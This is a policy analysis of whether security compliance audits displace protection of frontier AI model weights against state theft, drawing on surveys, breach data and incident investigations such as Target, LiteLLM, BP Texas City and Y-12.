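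The audits may have predicted so little because almost every company passed, so passing could do little to separate the safe companies from the rest. Auditors gave adverse opinions to 16.9% of companies in 2004 but only about 2% by 2009. Controls may have improved, or, as Westland noted, managers may have become better at convincing auditors.

Sarbanes-Oxley audits concern the accuracy of a company's accounts, and a hacker can steal customer records without altering the accounts. The fact that these audits predict hacking poorly is therefore only modest evidence about SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audits, which do examine defences against intruders.

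Under-reporting makes any such comparison harder. Westland cited estimates that between 3% and 30% of breaches become public. Suppose two companies each suffer ten break-ins. One has good logs because its auditor demanded them, so it notices and reports eight. The other, which is not audited, notices and reports two. A researcher who relied on the reports would conclude that the audited company had suffered four times as many break-ins.

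### From ordinary breaches to theft by a state

Nearly all of these studies measure whether required security prevents the breaches it was meant to prevent. Crowding out affects security work that isn't required, so most of the studies can't settle whether it occurred, regardless of how well the rules worked.

The best evidence for diversion is the four months of preparation in New York and the higher losses among hospitals with encryption, but it is indirect because nobody measured the work left undone. A ceiling effect clearly doesn't occur everywhere, but shop owners with cheap certificates and organisations that do only what the checklist requires remain plausible cases of it. None of these studies tested whether a security team's credibility carries over to matters outside the audit.

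The broad claim that compliance makes organisations less secure has the least support. Immature hospitals became more secure when they complied, and hospitals under regulatory pressure generally had fewer breaches. Some developers may also have been immature in this sense when their first large customer asked for a SOC 2 report.

None of these findings transfers easily to theft by a state, partly because the breaches are so different. In Miller and Tucker's data, hacking accounted for only 2% of breaches in the medical sector, and nearly all the rest came from theft, lost equipment and fraud. A hospital could prevent most of its recorded breaches by locking up its laptops, but that would do little to stop an intelligence service.

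Partial improvements also protect less well against determined attackers than against opportunistic ones. Suppose a company has 100 weak points and an audit leads it to fix 90. A criminal who tries one at random and then moves on to another company now fails nine times out of ten. An intelligence service that wants this particular company's model can keep trying until it finds one of the remaining ten, so the audit may only have delayed the theft.

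Finally, such thefts are probably too rare for statistics of this kind. Suppose a state steals a model once in every 100 years of a developer's operation, and that audits double the risk. Following ten developers for five years gives 50 years of operation, with an average of 0.5 thefts if audits had no effect and 1 if they doubled the risk. That difference would be too small to detect even if every theft came to light, and a competent intelligence service would try to hide them all. Staged attacks would give researchers more data. A developer could hire a team to imitate an intelligence service before its first audit and again a year later, and compare how far the team got each time.

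## What security managers and reviews of regulated industries report

A company's security chief knows which of her requests the board turned down and the reasons it gave. Breach statistics don't include this information, so researchers who want to know whether audit checklists determine security budgets have to ask the people who propose those budgets.

### Forty executives on how they get money

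For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them heads of information security. Most worked for large American organisations in finance, retail, health care and government. IBM, which sells security services, sponsored the study and supplied the names of most interviewees, so the sample may lean towards organisations that already took security seriously.

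When the executives ranked their three main reasons for investing in security, they most often chose reducing perceived risk, followed by compliance, with everything else far behind. Compliance took up a significant part of their budgets and their staff's time, and several said invoking it was the most reliable way to get a project funded. But none thought compliance could deal with all their problems, so they needed other arguments for work that no rule required.

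Few executives outside government felt short of money. Across the sample, 88% said their security budget had grown, largely because recent data thefts, such as the one at the health insurer Anthem, had alarmed their boards. Boards that did object often doubted that the security team could carry out so many projects. Skilled people were hard to find, and one executive had spent months trying to fill three posts. If audits diverted anything at these companies, it was therefore more likely staff time than money. Slightly more than half of the executives still thought their organisation spent too little.

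The clearest complaints about diversion came from the federal government, where money was tight and a 2002 law required regular security reviews. One security chief was responsible for several hundred systems. His inspectors began work in January, sent first results in June or July, and delivered their report in November. He then had to write plans for fixing each weakness and get them approved, and by late January the inspectors were asking about his progress. Federal security chiefs said the time and money this process took distracted them from improving security. But Moore and colleagues spoke to only three federal executives and warned against generalising from them.

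The interviews also include a few cases that look like a ceiling effect. Five executives felt that senior management didn't support them enough. Their companies had not recently suffered from poor security and saw no need to do more than regulations required. But companies that saw so little danger would probably have spent even less on security without regulations.

Many executives used a framework, a structured method for listing and prioritizing risks. Some adopted one from NIST or ISO, and others wrote their own. Frameworks helped them explain to a board what a project would cost and which risk it would reduce. Moore and colleagues worried that some companies were using them as a more advanced checkbox. At least one executive said his main goal was to comply with the framework as fully as possible and keep audit findings low. Another noticed that his team put a lot of effort into maintaining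 its ranked list of risks but routinely ignored the top ten and worked on the eleventh, which they believed was the real danger.

A security chief at a financial firm wanted to move it away from a culture centred on compliance. He listed the attackers he expected, including foreign states, and worked out what each would have to do at every stage of an attack. There were almost endless ways to get in, but every thief had to get the data out, so he started with defences against the later stages. He and the chief information officer took the plan to the chief executive and got three years' funding. This is almost exactly what should be difficult if the credibility version of crowding out is right, and it shows that management will sometimes pay for defences against states. But a bank that loses its customers' accounts suffers much of the damage itself, which is less true of a developer that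 loses its model weights.

A security chief's ability to persuade a board also depends on what its members understand. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, found that directors without expertise often ask superficial questions, such as how things are going. Some rely on the security chief to teach them how to oversee her. She can use that role to put theft by a state on the agenda, but she can also satisfy such a board with a clean audit report.

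### A larger survey, ten years later

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveys organisations about their spending every year. For *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), interviewers telephoned 1,080 professionals in all 27 member states between May and August 2025. ENISA doesn't sell audits, but as an EU agency it has some interest in finding that EU rules work. Organisations chose whether to take part, and 83% of those that did were large.

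The survey's best-known result is that 70% named regulatory compliance as a driver of their security investment. Calling it their main driver is too strong, because the *NIS Investments 2025 Survey data companion document* (2025) shows that respondents could choose up to three drivers, so compliance may have come third for many of them. Still, no other driver got more than 42%. The answer referred to laws, such as the EU's NIS2 directive on security in essential sectors, not to commercial audits like SOC 2.

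Spending prompted by a rule can bring more than compliance. When managers were asked what their investments had achieved, again with up to three answers, 45% named better compliance, 41% better management of risks, 35% faster or more accurate detection of incidents and 26% a better response to them. For the coming year, the most common aim was to buy or upgrade security tools (47%), and compliance wasn't among the top four. These plans are more ambitious than one would expect if most managers thought their job ended at compliance, but the survey can't show whether anyone carried them out.

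Many organisations hadn't got the basics right, so compliance requirements could not yet act as a ceiling on their security. In the previous year, 30% had not tested or assessed their security at all, and 28% usually took more than three months to fix critical flaws in critical systems. Half named fixing flaws as one of the hardest NIS2 requirements to meet.

In this survey, 76% of the organisations had trouble attracting security staff, a shortage that Moore and colleagues also found in America. Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025), in *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*, surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the United Kingdom and the United States and also found that limited resources and a lack of talent held firms back. Compliance work is most likely to displace other security work when staff and resources are short, but neither survey measured whether it did.

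### What customers accept as proof

Among ENISA's respondents, 63% require their suppliers to follow security standards and maintain certifications, but only 54% assess or audit their suppliers' risks. Asadi, Biering and colleagues (2025) studied such demands from the supplier's side in *No Silver Bullet*. They interviewed 16 people from 15 small and medium-sized Danish software companies and discussed the results with six of them at a workshop.

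Large customers made most of the demands. One customer liked a supplier's product, but the customer's data protection officer wouldn't allow the purchase without a SOC 2 report or something similar. Small customers usually asked for little. When one did ask for a certificate, the supplier told it to pay for the work, because that customer's business alone didn't justify the cost.

The supplier that had met the SOC 2 demand also did the work ISO 27001 requires and collected documents to prove it, but didn't get certified. Certification was too expensive, and the company feared that if it ever let a certificate lapse, customers would think its security had got worse. Companies like this may get most of the practical benefit of a standard without being certified.

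Some customers seemed to stop questioning a supplier's security once they saw a familiar auditor's name. A supplier audited by the accounting firm PwC said that customers asked questions during the sales pitch but concluded, "If PwC says it's OK, it's OK." Other customers sent questionnaires with 75 to 300 questions. One supplier asked what some of the questions meant, and more than once the customer didn't know.

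These stories support an assumption in the earlier pass/fail badge example, that customers stop inspecting once they see a badge. But some of the Danish companies also held meetings where they showed a customer their systems and code and answered its questions, so at least some customers still inspect closely even when there are certificates.

Asadi and colleagues asked how companies demonstrate their security, so the interviews don't show whether any company stopped improving its security after an audit. The suppliers were also guessing at their customers' reasoning. A bank that accepts PwC's assessment without question may have checked the supplier in other ways.

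### Fixed steps or fixed results

If audits reward the wrong work, differently written requirements might reward better work. In a RAND study of other industries, Mitch and colleagues compared the main ways to write them. They say they reviewed seven regimes, but one of their tables lists eight: FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services, and regimes covering chemical sites, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified information, defence contractors, health records and payment cards.

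Between January and March 2025 they also held 17 interviews with people from the federal government, the AI industry and the security profession. Relatively few interviewees were current employees of AI developers, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. The interviews focused on which protections AI developers find hardest and how the government could help. They weren't designed to test whether audits displace other work.

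| Type of requirement | What the rule sets | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The measures a company must take | Detailed procedures for contractors who handle classified information | The company completes the steps and assumes it is secure |
| Outcome-based | The result a company must achieve | 18 performance standards for high-risk chemical sites | The company chooses measures that are too weak |
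| Risk-informed | Protection that matches the company's own risks | Risk assessments by health care providers | The company lacks the skill to judge its risks |

A prescriptive rule might require a site to build a fence. That makes sense for an isolated chemical plant, but some universities keep dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus. Fencing the whole campus would cost a lot and protect the chemicals less than good locks on the building would. An outcome-based rule would require both sites to keep intruders away from the chemicals and let them decide how.

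A prescriptive rule for protecting model weights might require encryption and a quarterly review of who has access. An outcome-based rule might require that a criminal gang with a given budget be unable to copy the weights. The prescriptive rule is much easier to audit, because checking the outcome-based rule requires someone to judge whether the defences would work, and two competent auditors could disagree.

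The warning about "check-the-box" compliance concerns prescriptive rules. It rests mainly on an interview with one security expert, though a 2011 government report on the electricity grid also supports it. Another interviewee, a security manager, preferred the prescriptive rules for classified information because they were clear and easier to follow. Neither interviewee gave figures.

Flexible rules have the opposite problem, because they let a company choose cheap measures. Mitch and colleagues therefore thought it critical that a regulator review each company's security plan, which takes many skilled officials. Flexibility can also create a good deal of paperwork. Small health care providers, for example, struggled to write the risk assessments that American law requires.

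Security guidance can also go out of date under outcome-based rules, which set the required results and let companies choose how to achieve them. This flexibility is supposed to help companies adapt to new threats. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites was part of such a regime, but an independent review in 2020 found that the department had not reviewed or updated it in more than ten years and that some sites no longer considered it relevant.

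Defence contractors provide the best evidence that outside checks matter. The Department of Defense at first let them certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication and were poor at managing software flaws and protecting sensitive government information. The department has since required many contractors to pass an independent assessment to remain eligible for contracts. Health regulators had a similar experience when they began auditing organisations that had previously assessed themselves.

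These cases are evidence against the idea that less auditing would free companies to do better security work. The contractors had avoided most of the burden of an outside audit, yet many hadn't taken basic security measures. Outside checks can still be poor, as the tests of payment card scanners showed, and they can be slow. FedRAMP took so long to approve new services that some federal agencies used unapproved ones.

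RAND had too little public data to say which kind of regime produces the best security, and its cases mostly show whether organisations complied. A prescriptive regime could have excellent compliance and mediocre security without the available data showing it. The review also has no comparison group of similar companies outside the rules. The chemical sites may eventually provide something close to one, because the legal authority for their programme expired in 2023. A researcher who could inspect them before and after that date could see what they stopped doing once nobody enforced the standards.

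### Stated motives and actual causes

Interviews are good for learning which arguments work inside a company. They showed that security chiefs cite compliance to get funding, and that a supplier fears losing a certificate more than never having one. A breach database would not have shown either.

The same habit makes surveys of motives hard to interpret. Suppose a security chief wants better logs so that she can catch spies. She knows the board approves anything an auditor demands, so she calls the logs a compliance project and gets the money. A survey would count them as spending driven by compliance, although she cited compliance only to get them funded. It would also miss any plan, such as one for isolated storage, that she dropped because she couldn't describe it as compliance.

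Interviews also don't establish the direction of causation. In Moore and colleagues' study, three of the four executives who said that management didn't support them also said that compliance was their main way to win more budget. Years of hearing about compliance may have taught those boards to pay for the minimum, or the boards may never have cared about security, leaving compliance as the only argument. Four interviews can't settle which explanation is right, and a larger sample probably couldn't either if the interviewer asked only for opinions.

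A better interview would begin with documents. A researcher could ask a frontier developer's security chief for records of every project she proposed in the two years around the company's first SOC 2 audit, including the dates, the staff assigned and the board's decisions. If the developer postponed a project that would have protected its model weights, the researcher could check whether the project's engineers moved to audit work that month and whether they returned.

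## Investigations of breaches and accidents at organisations that passed their checks

After a serious breach or accident, investigators sometimes get internal records that interviewers rarely see. They can read maintenance logs, question the people who were on duty, and find out which projects managers had cut. A retailer, a software company, an oil company and a nuclear site each had certificates, good ratings or improving safety figures before its breach or accident. These cases can help show whether managers neglected protection against disaster because routine results looked good.

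### Target's payment card certificate

In September 2013 an outside assessor certified that the American retailer Target met PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. On 12 November thieves got into its network. They stole about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* lists $248 million in costs that Target reported.

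Target's chief financial officer said in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (Mulligan, 2014) that "our systems" had met about 300 requirements. Target wrote more precisely in its annual report that the assessor had approved the portion of the network that handled payment card information.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), the thieves reportedly got into Target's network with a password they had stolen from a refrigeration contractor, which had remote access for billing and project management. PCI DSS required two-factor authentication for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system wasn't formally part of one. A former Target manager said the company rarely demanded two-factor authentication from such small contractors.

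The narrow scope explains how the thieves got in, but not how they then infected the tills, which handled card data and so should have been within the certified part of the network. Target's controls may have lapsed since September, the assessor may have missed a weakness, or perhaps a company could meet all the requirements and still be open to this attack. The committee's staff mentioned a theory that the thieves had used a default account in management software. PCI DSS required companies to change such accounts or remove them if unneeded, so if the theory is right, Target may have been breaking the standard despite its certificate. But the staff relied on press reports and outside experts' analyses, and Target had not yet finished its own investigation.

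Target also had software that detected the attack. It reportedly raised urgent alerts on 30 November and around 2 December, as the thieves installed the programs that would carry the data out. The security team didn't react, and had not allowed the software to delete such programs automatically. Target learned of the theft on 12 December, when the Justice Department called.

This case shows little sign of crowding out. Target had paid for a good alarm and then failed to act on it. The most suggestive evidence of crowding out is a Wall Street Journal report, cited by the committee's staff, that Target's security staff had raised misgivings about weaknesses in the tills before the attack. If managers dismissed those warnings because the company had just passed its assessment, that would be a ceiling effect. The committee's staff couldn't establish whether Target had acted on the warnings, let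 alone its reasons.

After the breach, Target strengthened the barriers between parts of its network, expanded two-factor authentication and sped up a $100 million move to chip cards. So it could find money for better security after a large loss. That is consistent with a ceiling effect, but also with Target having underestimated the danger.

### LiteLLM and the disputed audits

LiteLLM makes software that lets developers reach more than 100 AI models through one interface. Its package was downloaded about 3.5 million times on one day in March 2026. LiteLLM said on its website that it had SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. TechInformed, citing TechCrunch, reported that Delve, the compliance start-up accused of fabricating audit evidence, had handled the certification work.

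| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 20 March | An anonymous writer accuses Delve of faking compliance, and Delve denies it |
| 24 March | Attackers publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM; on the same day, Delve offers its customers free re-audits |
| 30 March | LiteLLM announces that it will seek new SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification with another compliance company, Vanta, and independent auditors |
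| April | Delve's founders deny the accusations again, after the start-up investor Y Combinator parts ways with the company |
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes a master key to one of its systems, and never revokes it |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to get in |
| 21 October | The attacker publishes another malicious version of LiteLLM |

The anonymous writer DeepDelver alleged in the post *Delve* that the company Delve gave customers invented records of board meetings and tests. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms approved them without checking. Delve replied that it doesn't conduct audits and that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports.

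The Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reported the founders' fuller defence, in which they said an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen company data and used it in a smear campaign. They also apologised to customers, saying Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard, and announced a new network of auditors.

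The published accounts describe accusations and denials, but no finding by a court or regulator. A class action may be under way, but the only report of one is WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a weak source. Even if the general accusations are true, they don't establish that LiteLLM's own reports were false.

The breach in March also had a cause that an honest auditor could have missed. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran whenever it built its software. LiteLLM said it had made the damage worse by keeping permanent release credentials where the scanner could reach them and by not pinning the scanner to a specific version. SOC 2 has a criterion on managing suppliers, so a good auditor might have asked about such tools. The tampering was part of a wider attack on Trivy's users, and its timing, days after the accusations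 against Delve, may be a coincidence.

The main failure in October was much simpler. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that staff quickly noticed in May that they had published the key. They removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but didn't revoke this one. More than four months later, the attacker used it to reach a credential with full control of the company's code.

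LiteLLM had also loosened a safeguard that week. Each release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. The company wanted to publish fixes more often, so it temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen the credentials of more than one engineer. Wang said that an attacker with the owner's powers could have removed the approval rule anyway.

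None of this suggests that audits had taken staff away from better work. LiteLLM relaxed the approval rule to release software faster, and revoking a leaked key is a routine task that compliance work is supposed to make reliable. More attention to ordinary controls would probably have helped. The certificates may still have done harm by reassuring customers who would otherwise have asked more questions, but there is no public evidence about how customers used them.

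### Three ways an audit can mislead

In a false audit, somebody reports checks that nobody made, as DeepDelver alleges happened at Delve. Better supervision of auditors might help, but adding requirements won't, because a person who invents evidence for 50 controls can invent it for 60. Mondaq's commentators suspect that such practices aren't the norm but say nobody can tell how widespread they are.

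An audit can also be honest but too narrow. The assessor at Target may have been right about every system he examined and still have learned nothing about the contractor's billing access. Auditors can address this by covering more systems, or at least by testing whether an intruder can get from the excluded systems into the important ones.

An honest audit can cover the whole organisation and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose an auditor confirms that an AI developer closes every departing employee's account within a day, at every site. That is useful, but it does little to show whether a spy who still works there can copy the model weights. To check that, the developer would need a different test, such as asking a trusted employee to try to smuggle out a dummy file as large as the weights.

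An honest audit of the wrong thing is the most likely of the three to crowd out protection against a catastrophe, because it takes up engineers' time as well as giving false reassurance. An oil refinery and a nuclear site are closer parallels than either data breach, because managers at both relied on routine performance measures while they were responsible for something that could kill many people.

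### Injury rates and the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when a tower overfilled with flammable liquid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) records that at 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed the operators 7.9 feet. Liquid then shot out of a vent stack and ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

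On the board's recommendation, BP set up and paid for an independent review of its five American refineries. Former Secretary of State James Baker led the review panel, usually called the Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Its members visited the refineries, interviewed staff, surveyed the workforce and sent in technical consultants.

The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means controlling dangerous materials and energy through work such as inspecting pipes, testing alarms and designing equipment that can withstand high pressure. A process safety failure can kill many workers at once, as well as people living nearby.

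BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved significantly. It also used those rates as its main measure of process safety. The Baker Panel concluded that this had given the company false confidence that it was dealing properly with the risk of a major accident. BP wasn't the only company to measure process safety this way.

Injury records are a poor measure of the risk of a major explosion. Suppose one refinery has a 1 in 50 chance of a major explosion each year, and a better-run refinery has a 1 in 500 chance. The first has about an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and the second about 98%. During that time, both can halve the number of sprained ankles by repairing their stairs. Their injury records may look the same, although the first refinery is ten times as likely to have a major explosion in any given year.

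BP had better information in some figures it tracked on process safety, but according to the panel, it apparently didn't understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. BP also combined the figures before they formally reached the heads of its refining and marketing business, so a refinery with bad figures no longer stood out. Executives either didn't receive warnings about particular refineries or didn't respond to them effectively.

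The panel had similar concerns about BP's process safety audits. BP relied on its own staff to do them, and the panel doubted the auditors' qualifications and the scope of the audits. The audits mostly checked whether the refineries had the management systems that the law required, and apparently not whether those systems worked well. They repeatedly found the same problems, including overdue equipment inspections. The audits therefore did produce some of the right warnings, but BP failed to follow through on them.

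The regulator made a similar mistake. EHS Today's *CSB* reported the Chemical Safety Board's finding that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had concentrated on sites with high injury rates and so paid less attention to other dangers. OSHA had not enforced its own process safety rules at plants like Texas City. This is fairly direct evidence of diversion, although of inspectors' attention rather than the company's money.

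It is harder to establish whether BP itself spent less on preventing explosions because its injury rates were good. Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007) reported the board's finding that executives had made major spending cuts in the six years before the explosion without assessing their effect on safety at the site. The Baker Panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects to save costs. These findings are compatible, because a general budget cut can damage safety even if executives never discuss safety.

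The panel concluded that BP hadn't always put adequate resources into process safety. It also found that head office had ordered so many well-meant initiatives that refinery staff were overloaded, and said this may have made process safety worse. This resembles the complaint that compliance work leaves engineers no time for anything else, although these initiatives were BP's own.

The good injury rates probably made the cuts easier to defend, since executives could cite them as evidence that safety was improving. Nobody has shown that the cuts would have been smaller without them. Refining companies have ordinary reasons to save money, and BP had not changed course after other warnings. Two other fatal incidents had occurred at Texas City in 2004 alone, and BP had not fully applied the lessons of serious accidents at its site in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000.

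Texas City supports the ceiling effect better than it supports the other versions of crowding out. Managers took a good injury rate as proof that they were controlling a different danger. A frontier developer's board could make the same mistake if it saw a steady fall in successful phishing emails and concluded that the model weights were safe from a foreign state. However, the injury rate was a statistic that BP chose to rely on, not a certificate from an outside auditor, so the case is evidence more about misread measures than about audits.

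### High ratings at the Y-12 nuclear site

The US Department of Energy (2007) sent its own sites an advisory on the Baker Panel's lessons from BP's mistakes, covering safety culture and process safety. Five years later, one of those sites had an embarrassing security failure.

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, and it planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Before dawn on 28 July that year, three trespassers cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the highly enriched uranium. Guards heard them hammering on its outer wall and assumed they were maintenance workers. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. The first officer to arrive by car didn't notice the trespassers until they walked up to surrender.

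The site had received high ratings despite such weakness. Senior officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the site, said it had ranked among the most innovative and best-performing in the weapons complex. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) traced the ratings to the contractors' assessments of their own performance. The local federal office used those assessments in its quarterly reports, and NNSA based its ratings on the reports. Each step made the judgment look more official, but no step added an independent check of the equipment.

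One outside review, in May 2012, concluded that the site had a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general didn't dispute this, but pointed out that the review covered only the alarm system. The check was sound but narrow, since detection isn't much use if the guards ignore the alarms. On the night of the breach, the alarms went off and a camera showed the trespassers at the fence, but the officer operating it failed to notice them.

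Contractors and federal officials received a daily list of broken security equipment but never worked out the faults' combined effect on the site. A camera covering the place where the trespassers came in had been out of service for about six months. When staff tested devices, they checked only that a signal was coming through. One device had a feature that would probably have revealed the trespassers at once, but the feature was broken, and nobody knew for how long.

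Officials had classified Y-12's cameras as "security significant" rather than critical, which allowed repairs to wait. At least one similar site, the Pantex plant in Texas, treated its cameras as critical. Y-12's classification made its record on critical repairs look better because unrepaired cameras did not count against it.

The federal officials who were supposed to supervise the contractors told the inspector general that they could no longer intervene under a new system of contractor self-government. They believed they could not demand a repair if the contractor had recorded the fault and put a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look whenever an alarm sounded. One official added that they had been told to judge whether the site was accomplishing its mission, not how. Contractors could therefore have complete paperwork while their equipment got steadily worse.

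The site was also reducing its protection. In December 2011 the NNSA told it to plan for a smaller security budget, saying this was mainly because the site's layout had changed and technology had improved. The guard contractor responded by ending nightly patrols inside the site and cutting the number of roving ones. It also planned to cut 70 jobs, but dropped that plan after the break-in. Years earlier, the NNSA had dropped plans for an extra barrier around the uranium building. One official defended that decision by saying the building was already strong enough, while others said the reason was cost.

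Y-12 also provides a clear example of diversion, though an audit didn't cause it. The same maintenance workers had to repair old equipment and install new technology for an $85 million security upgrade, and the site didn't hire more of them. They spent their time on the installation, and the list of repairs grew. This would support critics of audits if the upgrade had been a compliance project, but it was a security project that delayed other security work. That suggests the shortage of skilled workers matters more than whether their work is for compliance or security.

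The inspector general thought that unjustified confidence in the site's security may have led to complacency, which tentatively supports a ceiling effect. The high ratings probably made it harder to argue against the budget cuts, but nobody reported that the ratings had caused the cuts, and the NNSA gave other reasons for them.

Later reviews raised doubts about whether tougher checks would have been conducted honestly. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* examined how a written security test had leaked. An inspector had found the test in a guard official's patrol car the day before some of the guards were due to take it. Officials had sent it out for comment without detailed instructions for protecting it. A 2004 investigation had already confirmed that two members of the guard force saw computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance. A good score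 on such a test would have been poor evidence of how the guards would behave in a real incident.

More money didn't solve the problem quickly either. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the American watchdog group POGO, described a later inspector general's report on an upgrade of more than $50 million. The work was so poor that the project's managers and outside experts thought it needed extensive re-engineering. An organisation that can't maintain its cameras may not spend money saved on audits well, so those savings wouldn't necessarily buy better protection.

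### Why failures alone are poor evidence

Investigators chose all these cases because something had gone wrong. Suppose 1,000 companies have a certificate and 1,000 similar companies don't. In one year, 20 of the certified companies and 60 of the others have a breach. An investigator who studies only the 20 will find that the certificate failed to prevent a breach in every case, even though certified companies had a third as many breaches. She would read the same 20 files if only five of the companies without certificates had been breached, in which case the certificates might be doing harm. She can learn from the files how a check failed, but not whether having the check is better than not having it.

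Hindsight adds to the difficulty. Mulligan said that Target's systems logged more than a billion events a day, and software picked out a few hundred for the security staff to review. If the number was 300, the staff reviewed about 9,000 events in the month between the break-in and the call from the Justice Department. They didn't know which of them mattered, as an investigator now does, and the crucial alert reportedly had only a generic name. Their mistake may have been serious, but an investigator would probably also find neglected alerts in the logs of a company that had never had a breach.

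The Baker Panel partly avoided this problem by examining all five of BP's American refineries, not just Texas City, where the explosion happened. It found significant weaknesses in process safety culture at all of them. This makes it less likely that investigators saw weaknesses at Texas City only because they knew about the explosion. It also shows that such weaknesses don't always lead to disaster within a few years, so they can't fully explain why one happened at Texas City. However, the panel made no findings about how common these weaknesses were at other companies.

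Successful prevention leaves much less evidence than failure, and some of it becomes widely known only because something else failed. The people killed at Texas City had been in or near trailers close to the vent stack, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board later recommended better protection for people working in trailers. A refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had already moved its contractors' trailers out of the plant, and from 2013 it required blast-resistant ones for contractors during major maintenance. The board's investigators recorded these precautions after the refinery exploded in 2018.

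In a smaller example, from LiteLLM's account of October, the attacker first tried to get a malicious change approved through the normal process, but the company's strict approval rules blocked it. He then had to switch the restrictions off, which was more likely to attract attention. If he had given up when the rules blocked him, there would have been no malicious release and perhaps no public report. Companies could record attempts like this and which control stopped each one, but their records would need to be more complete than BP's. The Baker Panel thought BP's system was probably missing many near misses.

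## What frontier AI developers have done

Frontier developers advertise the same kinds of certificate that LiteLLM did. They also publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks. In 2026, two developers announced that they had postponed or stopped work for security reasons. These policies and announcements can't replace internal records, but they show some of what the companies chose to do while they held their certificates.

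### What the certificates cover

Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for its commercial products. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report and the same two ISO standards. It also lists a privacy certificate, compliance with the card industry's security standard (PCI DSS) for the part of ChatGPT that handles payments, and a Level 1 self-assessment in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry.

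OpenAI asked its SOC 2 auditor to examine more than security, the only required category. OpenAI says the report for January to June 2025 also covered confidentiality, availability and privacy. Confidentiality is the category that mentions trade secrets, so the auditor had some reason to consider model weights.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists eight products for businesses and schools and two for government, but no research or training systems. The products include the API platform, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. An audit of that platform may well protect the weights of released models, since those models have to run on servers behind it. Researchers may also log in through a system that the auditor tested. But a customer can't tell from the list how OpenAI protects a model that is still in training.

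The most dangerous AI models may never become products. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online essay from around May 2026, points out that developers keep research versions of their models that have no safeguards, and other versions trained to bring out dangerous abilities. Some of these models may never go through the tests that would trigger stronger security.

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their audits generously. OpenAI tells customers in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* that outside parties regularly audit its infrastructure "to ensure adherence to the highest security standards". Anthropic wrote in an account of its safety work that certifications provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks". A customer who took either statement at face value would see little need to ask about defenses against foreign spies, so the developer would earn less for providing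 them.

### Which attackers the frameworks name

The safety frameworks differ considerably in how they treat ordinary standards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collected passages from twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Eleven of the frameworks, including xAI's, covered the security of model weights. The table compares four.

| Developer | Attackers or security levels | Limits on the promise |
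|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Leaves out sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state |
| OpenAI | A list of practices for "High" capability models, such as access management and layered defences, with no attackers named | Leaves the details for "Critical" models to a later update |
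| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL2 for models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, SL4 for models that could automate it | Says the whole field must take on SL4 |
| Meta | Hacking and theft in general, with access only for a core team or, at the highest risk, a few experts | At the highest risk, only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |

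Anthropic's entry describes its ASL-3 security standard, the protections it applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard required Anthropic to align its security with industry frameworks and "as needed, extend" them. In its October 2024 plans, kept in a log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company cites ISO 27001 as a model for how a council of executives should approach risk. The plans also include searching offices for listening devices and planting fake model weights to catch intruders, neither of which ISO certification requires.

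OpenAI's framework likewise combines industry best practice with the company's own measures, and Google DeepMind's uses RAND's scale. In these passages ordinary standards are a base to build on, which is evidence against the idea that companies see certification as the most they need to do, at least among the people who wrote the frameworks.

A framework can also lead a developer to do only what the framework requires. METR quotes xAI's condition for deploying a system, which requires the model to lie less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. Anyone with the test can check that number, which makes it an attractive target. But a model could pass even if its weights were stored on a poorly secured server.

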